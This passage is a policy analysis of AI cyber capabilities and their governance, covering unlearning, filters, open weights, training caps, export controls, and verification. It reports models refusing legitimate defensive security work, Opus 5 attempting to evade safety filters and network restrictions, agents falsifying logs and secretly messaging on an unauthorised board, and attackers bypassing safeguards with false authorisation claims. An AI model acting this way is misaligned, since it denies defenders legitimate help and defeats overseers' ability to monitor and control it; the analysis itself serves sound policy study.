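Unlearning is training meant to remove a finished model's knowledge of a subject. Researchers usually test it on cybersecurity with multiple-choice questions, comparing the model's answers about attack techniques with its answers about ordinary computing.

The reported cost to computing knowledge varies with the method:

- *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a method that greatly reduced scores on attack questions and had little effect on general computing questions.
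- *AGT^AO* (2026) found that one existing method cut a model's score in college computer science from 50 to 15, below the 25 that guessing would earn on a test with four options. Its own method kept the score at 51.
- *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) found that unlearning with an existing collection of cybersecurity texts caused a large drop in general ability, and proposed having another AI model write the collection instead.

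A good method and well-chosen text can remove a model's textbook knowledge of attacks with little damage to its other skills. But a quiz on that knowledge does not test whether the model can break into a system. A model that can no longer name a technique might still find the mistake in FFmpeg, because that takes only a careful reading of the code.

Shankar, Bhardwaj and Doshi (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, ask whether current unlearning methods remove knowledge or only stop a model from expressing it under ordinary questioning. They add that the methods assume the target knowledge can be cleanly isolated, which is only approximately true in large models. Glarou and Jaggi note that a few rounds of further training can undo unlearning. A developer that keeps its weights private can prevent others from doing this, but it can also use filters, which leave the model's knowledge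 intact for trusted customers.

### Refusals, filters and account checks

The remaining measures leave the skill in the model and control who can use it. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, run filters that check exchanges in real time, and vet or suspend accounts.

Filters can be very effective while the developer runs the model. CyberScoop reports that Opus 4.8 without filters could reproduce nearly 80 percent of known flaws in open-source projects from a short description, and that filters cut the rate to about 1 percent. In Anthropic's system, a small detector checks the model's internal signals on every request, and a separate AI model examines whatever the detector flags and helps decide whether to block it. Anthropic says a Fable 5 user who asks for cyber help gets roughly Opus 4.8's performance.

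Filters can lower a model's performance when they mistake ordinary work for an attack. In Anthropic's runs of FrontierBench, filters flagged 42 percent of the calls to Fable 5, spread over about a quarter of its attempts, and 5 percent of the calls to Opus 5. Fable 5 scored 33.7 percent and Opus 5 scored 44.4 percent, although the two models were almost level on the coding tests in the table above. The filters probably explain part of that difference, but FrontierBench also includes computational biology, so some of the flags may have had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

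Anthropic has since loosened one rule. Opus 5 helps anyone look for flaws in source code, which programmers do all the time, but not in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work from. Customers who need more can apply for an exemption, as vetted defenders do under trusted access. The looser rule suits the company's coding customers, but it also lets anyone use the model to find flaws in any source code they have, including that of open-source projects.

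None of these measures is complete, as the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards in June showed. Filters may also have to contain the model itself. During internal use of Opus 5, Anthropic found that the model tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored responses. These attempts served the user's task rather than an aim of the model's own, but an agent handling millions of requests would still make a number of them.

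### What publishing the weights does

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explained in July 2026 that publishing a model's weights permanently removes the protection of filters and account checks. AISI also found that safeguards barely impeded its tests of recent open-weight models.

Only measures built into training can still work after a model's weights are published, and removing cyber skill during training is harder than removing biological knowledge. A developer could still make misuse more difficult with methods like Glarou and Jaggi's. But someone who downloaded the model could improve its attack skills by giving it the missing texts, connecting it to hacking tools and training it on exploit exercises.

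Defenders' head start therefore depends on how far open models trail closed ones. AISI based its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag on two Chinese models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates a third model's lag using a cyber index from Epoch AI, a research organisation. The American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared the overall ability of one of the models with that of its American rivals.

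| Open-weight model | What was tested | Comparable closed model came out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months earlier |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network intrusions | Almost 7 months earlier |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months earlier |
| GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months earlier |

GLM-5.2's lag in general ability falls within the range of its lag on cyber tasks, as one would expect if general and cyber ability grow together. AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance. It considers the intrusion tests weaker evidence than the short tasks because there are fewer of them.

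Open models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimates that one long intrusion attempt costs about $85 with either of the two closed models it compared, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with a weaker model could therefore afford many more attempts, which matters if some targets are easy.

But the July figures do not predict how soon open models will match the closed ones that appeared from April onwards. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, gave a first indication. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated intrusion, in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview first did so. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in Chrome's V8, it produced no complete exploits, while the most capable American models produced about twenty on average.

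The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. A developer that trains its model on the answers of a closed model with strict filters would collect plenty of good code but few exploits. If so, filters on closed models also slow the spread of exploit skill to open models, which would be a reason to keep the filters strict. Nobody has shown that distillation is the cause, though, and a developer with enough chips could train a model on exploit writing directly.

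### A limit on general ability instead

If nobody can reliably remove cyber skill from a capable model, governments could limit how capable models become. The most detailed draft of such a limit is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI's researchers wrote to prevent AI that far exceeds human ability. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

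The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in the 2025 American rule on model weights. It would have ruled out two open-weight models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took roughly four and five times that much computing. Anyone who owns more than 16 advanced chips (16 were worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Members would also restrict research into better training methods. People could keep using existing AI models.

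The drafters mainly worry about human extinction. But they point out that a halt would also address other dangers, including large-scale cyberattacks, and that governments might support it even if they did not share that worry.

The main advantage of a training cap for a cyber treaty is that nobody has to decide what counts as cyber skill. Inspectors would only have to count chips and computing operations. The cap would apply before a model exists, so it would cover both open-weight models and secret military ones, if governments let inspectors see their chips. It would also stop the development of ever stronger models for cyberattacks while hospitals and utilities caught up on security repairs.

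However, a cap would leave existing models in use, including those that anyone can already download and the strongest closed models, two of which solved Zero Energy. Users could make existing models better at cyberattacks by adding tools or a modest amount of further training, which takes far less computing than building a new model.

Computing power is also an imperfect measure of a model's ability. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that capping it would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would continue to improve models of the same size. MIRI's researchers accept this, so they would also restrict research. That makes their proposed agreement much more intrusive, since governments would have to supervise what scientists study and publish as well as what companies build.

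The drawbacks would affect everyone who uses AI. The drafters list the loss of beneficial abilities, some new openings for authoritarian abuse, the end of the American lead, possible leaks of secrets through inspections, and costs to industry and financial markets. They argue that the danger of extinction outweighs these drawbacks, but they think humanity would probably survive the other dangers they list, including cyberattacks. A government worried only about hacking would give up new medicines and better software to prevent harm that it might reduce with less sacrifice through filters, delayed publication of weights and faster repairs. Defenders would also lose access to better models for writing patches, although they are currently limited more by the number of people who can check and install patches.

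Cyber risk alone is therefore a weak reason for a general cap, but it could add to support for one that governments wanted for other reasons. It might also justify a shorter cap, which raises the question of how the cap would end.

### How a cap could end

Finke reviewed eight sets of international agreements, from the naval treaty of 1922 to the Paris climate agreement, and found that none named specific conditions under which it would lapse. Most only set out how a dissatisfied member may leave. He argues that the condition for relaxing a cap on AI should track the real level of risk, and that it should be easy to verify that the condition has been met, but he notes that these two aims usually conflict. Governments would also want to keep some freedom to leave, and would trust a condition more if an earlier treaty had used it successfully.

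He recommends that China and the NATO countries agree to a cap for a fixed period. They would set up a new organisation at the start, and by the end it would specify the conditions for safe development. A fixed date is easy to check, but developers who expected the cap to lapse could use the time to prepare larger training runs.

A cap that governments adopted partly because of cyberattacks could have a more concrete condition for lifting it than one aimed at superintelligence. Governments could ask, for example, that operators of power grids and hospitals install urgent patches within a month, and that a given share of widely used software be free of the flaws that current models can find. Auditors could measure patching times fairly well, but the measure of flaws would need constant revision, because each new way of running an old model might reveal more of them.

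Finke would also let a member withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. He bases this period on how quickly a data centre for frontier AI has been built so far, so that other members could keep pace with a rival that had begun to build. Four months is too short for defenders, since the slower hospitals in the earlier example took a year to install a single patch.

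## Whether defensive use can be told from offensive use

A cap on AI training would restrict the people who defend hospitals as much as the criminals who attack them. An agreement that exempts defenders would need a way to distinguish the two groups, even though they spend much of their time on the same work.

### One flaw and four finders

Suppose that a program hospitals use to exchange X-ray images has a flaw. The company that makes the program, a security tester hired by a hospital, a criminal gang and a foreign intelligence service each install a copy on their own computers and set an AI agent to search it. All four agents find that the program never checks the length recorded in each image file, so a file with a false length crashes it.

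Many crashes are useless to an attacker, so the agent writes an exploit that turns this one into control of the machine. It shows that the exploit works by making the program open something harmless, traditionally the calculator. The maker needs this proof to decide which flaws to repair first, and the tester needs it to convince the hospital. The gang and the intelligence service need the same exploit, but with a command that copies patient records in place of the one that opens the calculator.

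So far nobody has accessed anyone else's computer. The gang may already be breaking a law against possessing attack tools with criminal intent, but its exploit looks like the other three.

| | Software maker | Hired tester | Criminal gang | Intelligence service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authorisation: whose machines the exploit runs on | Its own | The hospital's, under a contract | Victims' | A foreign target's |
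| Disclosure: who learns of the flaw | Its engineers, then its customers | The hospital, and usually the maker | Nobody, or a buyer | Its own government, which may tell the maker |
| Retention: how long the flaw stays secret | Until a patch is ready | Until a patch or an agreed deadline | As long as it earns money | Possibly years |
| Use: what the exploit is for | Repair | A report | Theft or ransom | Spying or disruption |

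Defenders and attackers first behave differently when they run an exploit on someone else's machine, because defenders have the owner's permission. Telling the software's maker about the flaw is a less reliable sign of defensive intent, since a security tester's contract may forbid it. Keeping the flaw secret means little in the first weeks, because an honest finder also stays quiet until a patch exists, but it means much more after a year. An attack is the clearest evidence, but it comes too late to prevent harm such as a hospital losing its records.

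An AI company that hosts the agent sees the part of the work that all four have in common. Most of the evidence that would distinguish them is elsewhere, in a contract, an email to the maker, or the address someone later sends the file to.

### The Wassenaar control on intrusion software

Governments tried to separate defensive from offensive uses of conventional software in 2013. The Arab Spring had exposed sales of Western surveillance tools to governments that spied on dissidents, and campaigners pressed Britain to restrict the trade. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) reports that Britain and France then persuaded the Wassenaar Arrangement to add "intrusion software" to its list of dual-use goods.

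The definition covered software designed to escape monitoring tools or defeat a computer's protections, if it also extracted data or made a program follow outside instructions. The X-ray exploit would probably qualify. But the members controlled only the technology for developing intrusion software and the products that create, deliver, operate or communicate with it, such as the console a police force uses to run its spyware, and not the intrusion software itself.

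In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2015) published a draft rule to apply this text. Sellers would have needed a licence to export to any country except Canada (Visual Compliance, 2015). BIS said that commercial products for testing a network's defences would need licences, and potentially so would any exploit that a researcher sent abroad or showed to a foreign colleague. The draft contained no exception for security research.

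Symantec and FireEye objected that the definition also described protective software, which hooks into other programs and changes how they run. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, told BIS that the wording was "overbroad, vague" and would damage American cyber-defence companies. According to Learn Export Compliance, other critics described a researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign company's software and is then delayed by the rule, which would have helped only the attackers who already knew of the flaw.

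BIS scrapped the draft that September, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2015). The United States then asked the other 40 members for narrower language, which it failed to get in December 2016 but obtained a year later. The 2017 text limited the control on operating software to software for "command and control" of intrusion software. It exempted updates authorised by a system's owner, and technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an incident. Hinck noted that the broad definition of intrusion software remained, so the controls might still cover some legitimate tools.

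BIS issued an American rule in October 2021, and it took effect the following March. Its main new feature was an exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which let companies send most of the controlled items to most countries without a licence. The exception did not cover government customers in countries such as China and Russia, or most private customers there. It also did not apply if the exporter knew, or had reason to know, that someone would use the item against a computer system without the owner's or operator's authorisation. Microsoft objected that researchers often cannot tell whether someone they correspond with abroad is acting for a government, but BIS kept the restriction on government customers in its final rule of 2022.

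### What a clause on AI systems can learn from it

American regulators started by looking at what the software does, and over eight years moved to asking who receives it and whether the target's owner has agreed. An AI clause that started with function would probably change in the same way, and several generations of models would be released in the meantime.

Wassenaar's control raises a further problem because it covers software "specially designed" to generate intrusion software. It would probably not cover a general-purpose model that writes excellent exploits, since that model was designed to do many things, but it would probably cover a weaker agent that a security firm had tuned to write exploits for its clients. The control could therefore burden the defender's tool and leave the stronger model unrestricted. A clause covering anything able to generate an exploit would include every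 good programming assistant.

The 2017 exemptions are more useful to copy because they protect an activity regardless of the tool used. Under an equivalent AI clause, a British tester could send a Japanese software maker an exploit, the prompts that produced it and the agent's record of its work without waiting for a licence. Drafters could also have avoided the worst of the 2015 dispute by consulting professional network testers before publishing anything.

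### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France returned to the problem in February 2024 with the Pall Mall Process, which brings governments, companies and campaigners together to discuss the market in commercial hacking tools. The market includes spyware, exploit brokers and hackers for hire. British intelligence believes that about a hundred countries have bought such capabilities, according to Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?*

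The UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) calls the use of intrusion tools irresponsible if it threatens security, human rights or the stability of cyberspace and either lacks appropriate safeguards and oversight or is inconsistent with international law or the UN norms. Under the code, supporting states should write national rules, define legitimate testing and research, license exports to a specific user for a defined purpose, and have an independent body review their own use. According to the code, AI is expected to improve defence but also to make intrusion tools more widely available and harder to monitor.

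Paulus (2025), in *Tackling the Proliferation of Cyber Intrusion Capabilities*, finds the definition too loose to judge by, because the code does not explain what happens when a practice complies with domestic law but violates human rights. A spy agency that used the X-ray exploit to read a foreign minister's medical file could cite a statute, an overseer and a security purpose, and claim to have acted responsibly.

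Twenty-five states had endorsed the code by June 2025, including the United States, Japan, South Korea and 17 members of the European Union. Latvia and Belgium joined later that year. Some supporters, such as Greece, Hungary and Poland, have faced accusations of abusing spyware. Israel, India and Spain have not endorsed the code. Neither have Cyprus and the United Arab Emirates, although both supported the original declaration. The absence of Israel and India matters most because they host commercial suppliers.

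The Process turned to companies in November 2026, with new guidelines under which businesses that develop, sell or finance hacking tools should vet customers, build in safeguards against misuse, and stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk (Martin, 2026, *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*). The guidelines carry no penalties, but governments are supposed to apply pressure as customers and licensing authorities.

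Forty-three countries attended the conference and only 14 adopted the guidelines. Dnews' *Η Ελλάδα δεν συνυπέγραψε τους διεθνείς κανόνες για το spyware* ("Greece did not co-sign the international rules on spyware") lists them: Austria, the Bahamas, Costa Rica, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to Computertrends' *Británie a Francie představily první pravidla pro firmy obchodující s hackerskými nástroji* ("Britain and France present first rules for companies trading in hacking tools"), the guidelines do not restrict any use that states consider legitimate for national security, defence, fighting organised crime or cybersecurity. The organisers named AI and growing automation as subjects for further work.

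Human rights groups think the guidelines fall short, according to *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026). Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN special rapporteur, made a deeper criticism, telling Panagiotopoulos that the Process encourages and anticipates more use of spyware. The reply is that many governments will buy these tools anyway, and a code at least gives critics something to cite. But the code has no accountability mechanism, which weakens that reply, and Paulus thinks governments with smaller intelligence agencies are unlikely to accept one voluntarily.

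The Process leaves out tools that governments build for themselves, so it would not cover an attack agent that a state made from a free open-weight model.

### How AI companies sort the requests

AI developers already have to separate attackers from defenders. Anthropic sorts risky cybersecurity requests to its Opus and Sonnet models into two groups: "prohibited use", which has almost no defensive purpose, such as writing ransomware or extracting data in bulk, and "high risk dual use", which includes work that defenders also do, such as exploiting a vulnerability. Filters block both by default, but verified customers can apply to have the dual-use block lifted.

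According to Anthropic, applicants describe their organisation and their security work, and attest that they have the security controls their tier requires. Independent researchers can get only the lowest tier, Defense Access, and the higher tiers are for organisations. Every tier forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and physical damage.

The best measurement of how often safeguards stop defenders comes from older models. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request had a legitimate purpose. Overall, the models refused 12.2 percent of the requests, counting vague answers as refusals. The rate was 19.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2 percent for GPT-4o and 6.6 percent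 for the open-weight Llama 3.3.

| Type of request | Share refused |
| --- | --- |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |

Words such as "exploit" or "payload" raised the refusal rate from 11.2 to 30.5 percent. The rate was 21.8 percent for students who stated that they had permission and 11.6 percent for those who did not. When the researchers retried the same tasks without the statements of permission, refusals fell to 13.7 percent. Part of that fall may be due to chance, since a model can refuse a request once and accept it the next time.

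The models could not verify that the students had permission. According to Ankura (2026), the attacker who began breaking into nine Mexican government agencies in December 2025 got past AI safeguards partly by claiming to be a paid bug hunter. A typed claim of authorisation is therefore very weak evidence, and a model that accepted it would help anyone who made the same claim. Verified accounts are meant to provide better evidence from outside the conversation.

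2026 models may not refuse at the same rates, because their developers have since added separate filters and vetting. Anthropic acknowledges that its filters still sometimes block allowed security work. Such filters also burden defenders more than attackers, because an attacker can switch to an open-weight model without filters, while a hospital's security team usually has to use the products its employer has approved.

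### When governments keep the flaws they find

An intelligence service that finds the X-ray flaw must choose between telling the maker, which protects its own country's hospitals, and keeping a way into foreign ones. Several governments have procedures for this choice. Under the American process, published in 2017, officials from several agencies weigh the risk to users against the flaw's value for spying, law enforcement or military operations. Every year they review the flaws they have kept secret. Britain described a similar procedure in 2018, with a presumption in favour of disclosure. The country's cyber-defence centre, the NCSC, runs the procedure and is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

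The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it did not say how long it had used them before disclosing them. Some flaws may also never reach review. In 2016 the FBI paid for a way into a locked iPhone that one of the San Bernardino attackers had used, and said that it could not submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the technical details.

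China's 48-hour reporting rules also forbid people to give unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. The Pall Mall code calls only for states to define a process for evaluating the flaws they discover, and a state could follow that process without disclosing any of them.

The NSA reportedly used EternalBlue, the exploit that later spread WannaCry, for more than five years, and warned Microsoft only after losing control of it. The case for keeping flaws secret depends on rivals not finding them. Ablon and Bogart, researchers at the RAND Corporation, estimated in 2017 from about 200 real exploits that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7 percent of a stock of zero-days each year. At that rate, an intelligence service with a hundred secret flaws still has 94 of them after a year. If AI raised the rate to 5.7 percent a month, it would have about 49. Outsiders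 would know the rest and might disclose them or attack with them. Better models therefore weaken the argument for secrecy, though they also make it easier to replace the flaws a service loses.

The same model may now be used for both offense and defense. In June 2026, according to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, reports suggested that Anthropic was helping the NSA deploy Mythos for offensive operations, while Project Glasswing's partners were using it to find and repair flaws. The Pentagon had agreements with eight companies to use their AI on classified systems. The flaws a model finds while protecting American hospitals could also be used to break into foreign hospitals that run the same software.

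Separating an agency's defensive and offensive teams would have limited effect, because the offensive team can run the model on the same program and will often find the same flaw. Requiring the defensive team to report every flaw it finds would work better, because the resulting patches would also stop the offensive team from using those flaws. An agency could evade this requirement by keeping its defensive team from scanning products it wants to attack.

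### Four places to draw the line

Negotiators could distinguish defensive from offensive use by what a tool does, who uses it, whether the target's owner consents, or what users do with the flaws they find.

| The line depends on | Defenders it would hinder | Attackers it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Function | Testers and makers who need working exploits | Intruders who use stolen passwords and ordinary administration tools |
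| User | Independent researchers and small foreign firms | Front companies, dishonest insiders and contractors doing offensive work |
| Owner's consent | Police who clean hijacked machines without asking each owner | Anyone still preparing an attack on a private machine |
| What happens to the flaw | Makers who need longer than the deadline to repair it | Intruders who use flaws that are already public |

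A tool's function separates defensive from offensive use only in extreme cases. A hospital's security team does not need software that encrypts strangers' files and demands payment, so banning a short list of such products would hinder defenders little. The list would not settle whether an exploit is defensive or offensive.

Vetting users is practical for a company that runs its own model, but it is a poor basis for a treaty because each government would vouch for its own firms and doubt everyone else's. The American memorandum of August 2026 on private cyber operations makes this worse by letting authorised companies attack foreign criminal groups. Officials are to presume that a group is criminal unless clear intelligence connects it to a government. The same company could therefore use the same staff and model to test a bank's defences and to break into a foreign server.

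The owner's consent is a better test. James Shires, a cybersecurity researcher whom Paulus cites, proposes separating "permissioned" from "unpermissioned" intrusion, which would leave ordinary testing alone and avoid arguments about who is responsible. The American rule of 2021 draws the same distinction. An owner can also prove consent without diplomatic involvement. Companies that issue security certificates for websites already ask applicants to place a particular file on the site, which only someone in control of it can do. An AI developer could require similar proof before letting an agent attack a network.

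An agreement could require members to make developers check for consent in this way before a hosted agent acts on an outside machine. It could make an exception for court orders, because defenders sometimes have good reason to act without consent. In 2021 the FBI obtained a warrant to remove hackers' access tools from hundreds of American email servers, and notified the owners afterwards. Acting on a foreign server would still require the agreement of the country where it is located.

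Consent does not cover the work that all four finders did on their own machines, so the agreement would need a separate rule for the flaws found that way. Members could promise that any flaw found through a publicly funded or trusted-access defensive programme would be reported to the software's maker within a fixed time. This adapts the last row of the table to cover only programmes that claim to be defensive, whose operators have the least reason to object.

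Even together, the two rules would not address most of the campaigners' concerns. No developer can check what an attacker does with downloaded weights. Intelligence services would insist on their own exception, since no major power is willing to renounce offensive operations, as RUSI observes, and perhaps fifty countries can now conduct them. Consent would also be hard to check on shared systems, where a hospital may agree to a test but the cloud company that owns the machines may not. The rules would mainly make hosted models harder to misuse, make them refuse honest testers less often, and stop governments from using defensive programmes to collect exploits.

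## What could be monitored, and by whom

Governments would accept rules on consent and on reporting flaws more readily if they could tell when a rival broke them. Nuclear inspectors can count warheads and measure radiation, and experts from rival countries can check each other's readings. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that AI has no equivalent method for detecting a harmful outcome before it happens. A cyber agreement would have to rely on weaker signs, found in places such as chip factories, developers' laboratories and victims' hard drives.

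### Chips and data centres

Large data centres are the easiest thing to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. These sites can be identified by their cooling equipment. Smaller sites look much like ordinary buildings.

Whether satellite monitoring helps depends on the size of the forbidden training run. Suppose an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, or about 40 percent of its peak. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the 2025 American rule on model weights, would take 32,000 chips three months at a site drawing more than 30 megawatts. A run of 10²⁴ operations, the upper limit in MIRI's draft treaty, would take only 1,000 chips a month, and satellites would probably miss it.

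To enforce a cap that low, inspectors would have to track chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, so inspectors could count new chips as they leave the factory. Chips already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company but, in a search limited to large sites, located the buildings for only 15 percent of them.

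Finding a building does not reveal what its chips are doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to find out:

- security features inside the chips that record their work;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure power use, for comparison with the work the owner has declared;
- whistleblower programmes;
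- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence agencies.

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually check rules on large-scale AI in these ways. But they expect that cheating governments could evade the methods that rely on chips, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soon, though their value depends on how loyal staff are to the cheating government. According to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), inspectors could immediately begin visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras if governments let them in.

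These methods suit projects that use thousands of chips for months. Breaking into networks with a finished model takes far less computing power, as the Toronto worm showed. Baker and colleagues think a small deployment's power use could fall within the sensors' margin of error, and that too few people would know about the deployment for whistleblowers to be reliable. Chip features and network taps might still confirm that a model's weights stay encrypted inside known machines.

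Random inspection of AI hardware would probably be better at detecting secret training of a large model than theft of a finished one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes fitting AI chips with security devices and testing one device in a thousand at random. If 1,000 devices had been tampered with, the test would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one. A government secretly training a large model would need many tampered devices, but a thief might need only one to take a finished model out of the system, and the test would have a 0.1 percent chance of catching it.

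### Tests, published weights, logs and victims

Test results are the most direct evidence of what a model can do. A foreign inspector would need to know that the company had tested the model it actually uses and that the test measured the right skill, without either side revealing its secrets to the other. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test in a sealed part of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved. They doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-funded state and consider the science of evaluation immature.

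Publishing a model's weights is much easier to notice than handing them privately to an army, which leaves no public sign. Anyone can download published weights and test them without the developer's permission, as AISI and CAISI did with Chinese models.

A company that hosts a model can see what customers ask it to do, and Anthropic discovered the 2025 espionage campaign from activity on its own service. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of finished models. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but Ansari rates none as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Further training can remove safeguards built into a model, although a hosting company's account checks may still work.

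Nearly 700 agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face and tried to conceal it by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Investigators would therefore need records that the agents could not alter.

Victims can examine their own machines without any foreign government's consent, but they may notice an intrusion late, as happened at the American companies that Volt Typhoon allegedly entered. The evidence they find rarely shows whether a person or an AI agent chose each step, so a victim may be able to prove that an attack took place but not that anyone broke a rule on AI.

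Intelligence agencies can learn more about a rival's cyber capabilities by breaking into its networks. An agreement that banned AI-enabled spying would therefore restrict one way of checking compliance with it. Earlier arms control treaties dealt with a similar problem by forbidding members to interfere with the satellites and other national means that rivals used for verification. No government is likely to promise not to interfere with foreign hackers inside its military networks.

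### What each limit would leave visible

| Limit | Sign of a breach | Who could see it | What would escape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cap on training | Large data centres, chip shipments | Intelligence agencies, chipmakers, inspectors | Small or scattered sites, further training of existing models |
| Ban on models above a cyber threshold | Test results | The developer and any testers it admits | Models that nobody submits |
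| Ban on publishing the strongest weights | The file itself | Anyone | Theft and private transfers |
| Controls on customers | Account records and licences | The company hosting the model, licensing officials | Front companies, downloaded models |
| Test of purpose | An agent's settings and instructions | Whoever holds the agent | Most military systems |
| Human choice of targets | Missing or false approval records | The attacker | Nearly every breach |
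| Ban on self-spreading agents | Copies on victims' machines | Victims and security firms | The sender's identity |
| Ban on attacking infrastructure | Damage or disruption | The victim, often the public | Hidden access, the attacker's identity |
| Duty to control and report stray agents | Entry without consent | The victim and the agent's operator | Intrusions that neither notices |
| Duty to report flaws found by defensive programmes | Flaws that the software's maker never heard about | Programme staff and auditors | Flaws that staff leave off the record |

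A cap on training works best when the permitted runs are so large that a violation needs a conspicuous building.

Testers can check a capability threshold only if the developer hands over its strongest version, and a secret military laboratory would hand over nothing.

If an agreement banned publishing model weights, every government could examine the evidence, and the same test could implicate or clear a developer. If the weights were uploaded anonymously, however, investigators would disagree about whether the developer had published them or someone had stolen them.

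Licensing officials can audit a company's customer list, but they may not recognise a front company on it.

A security firm could show an auditor its agent's settings to pass a purpose test, but an army would not show them to outsiders.

A rule requiring human control of targeting would be hard to verify, because a victim's logs record the commands an intruder ran but not who approved them, and the attacking government could create a record of approval afterwards. Self-spreading agents would be easier to monitor because they leave copies that researchers can analyse.

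A blackout is hard to hide, although engineers may need time to rule out an ordinary fault. A rule that also forbade planting an agent in a power company's network would be much harder to check, since the agent might do nothing for years.

The victim of a stray AI agent can show that an intrusion happened, but only the operator has the records that might show it was an accident, so this duty depends on communication between governments.

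Auditors could compare a defensive programme's list of flaws with the reports that software makers received, but they would miss any flaw that staff had never entered on the list.

### Who watches AI developers in late 2026

Existing monitoring covers companies. Britain's AISI probably knows more about frontier models' cyber abilities than any other outside body that publishes its findings, because developers let it test some models before release with the cyber safeguards off. It cannot legally require developers to hand over a model, and its tests do not show what customers do with the models after release. The American government gets similar early access through the voluntary scheme created by the June 2026 executive order. China requires developers of public generative AI services to file them with its internet regulator, but the required tests focus on forbidden content.

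The European Commission has the strongest legal powers. Under the AI Act, it presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. It can demand documents, bring in independent experts, test the model and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Developers that have signed the code of practice must report their model's involvement in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning of it, and a serious security breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days.

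The Commission can therefore see a developer's own assessment of cyber risk and check it. It can see less of what happens once companies start using the models. Ansari notes that current training thresholds create no duties for the computing used to run a finished model, and that regulators have not yet worked out how the AI Act applies to models companies use internally. The Commission also cannot monitor most government hacking because of the national security exemption.

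Outside evaluators working inside companies could see unreleased models and the records of internal tests, where several of the 2026 incidents began. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to this arrangement in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used such access in its August investigation of the Hugging Face attack and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. A tester with only the finished model could not have found this. But a company that invites evaluators can limit what they see and publish.

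On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. An auditor could check whether a company ran its promised cyber tests before release, which is different from testing the model. No court can enforce the accord, and it does not cover what governments do with the models they buy.

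### How the US-China incident channel would work

*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes alarm in both capitals after Mythos appeared. That alarm led to the September agreement on a channel. Each government published the commitment as a single sentence, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House did not specify in its text which agencies would run the channel or which events would justify using it, according to the Arabic news site Arab48.

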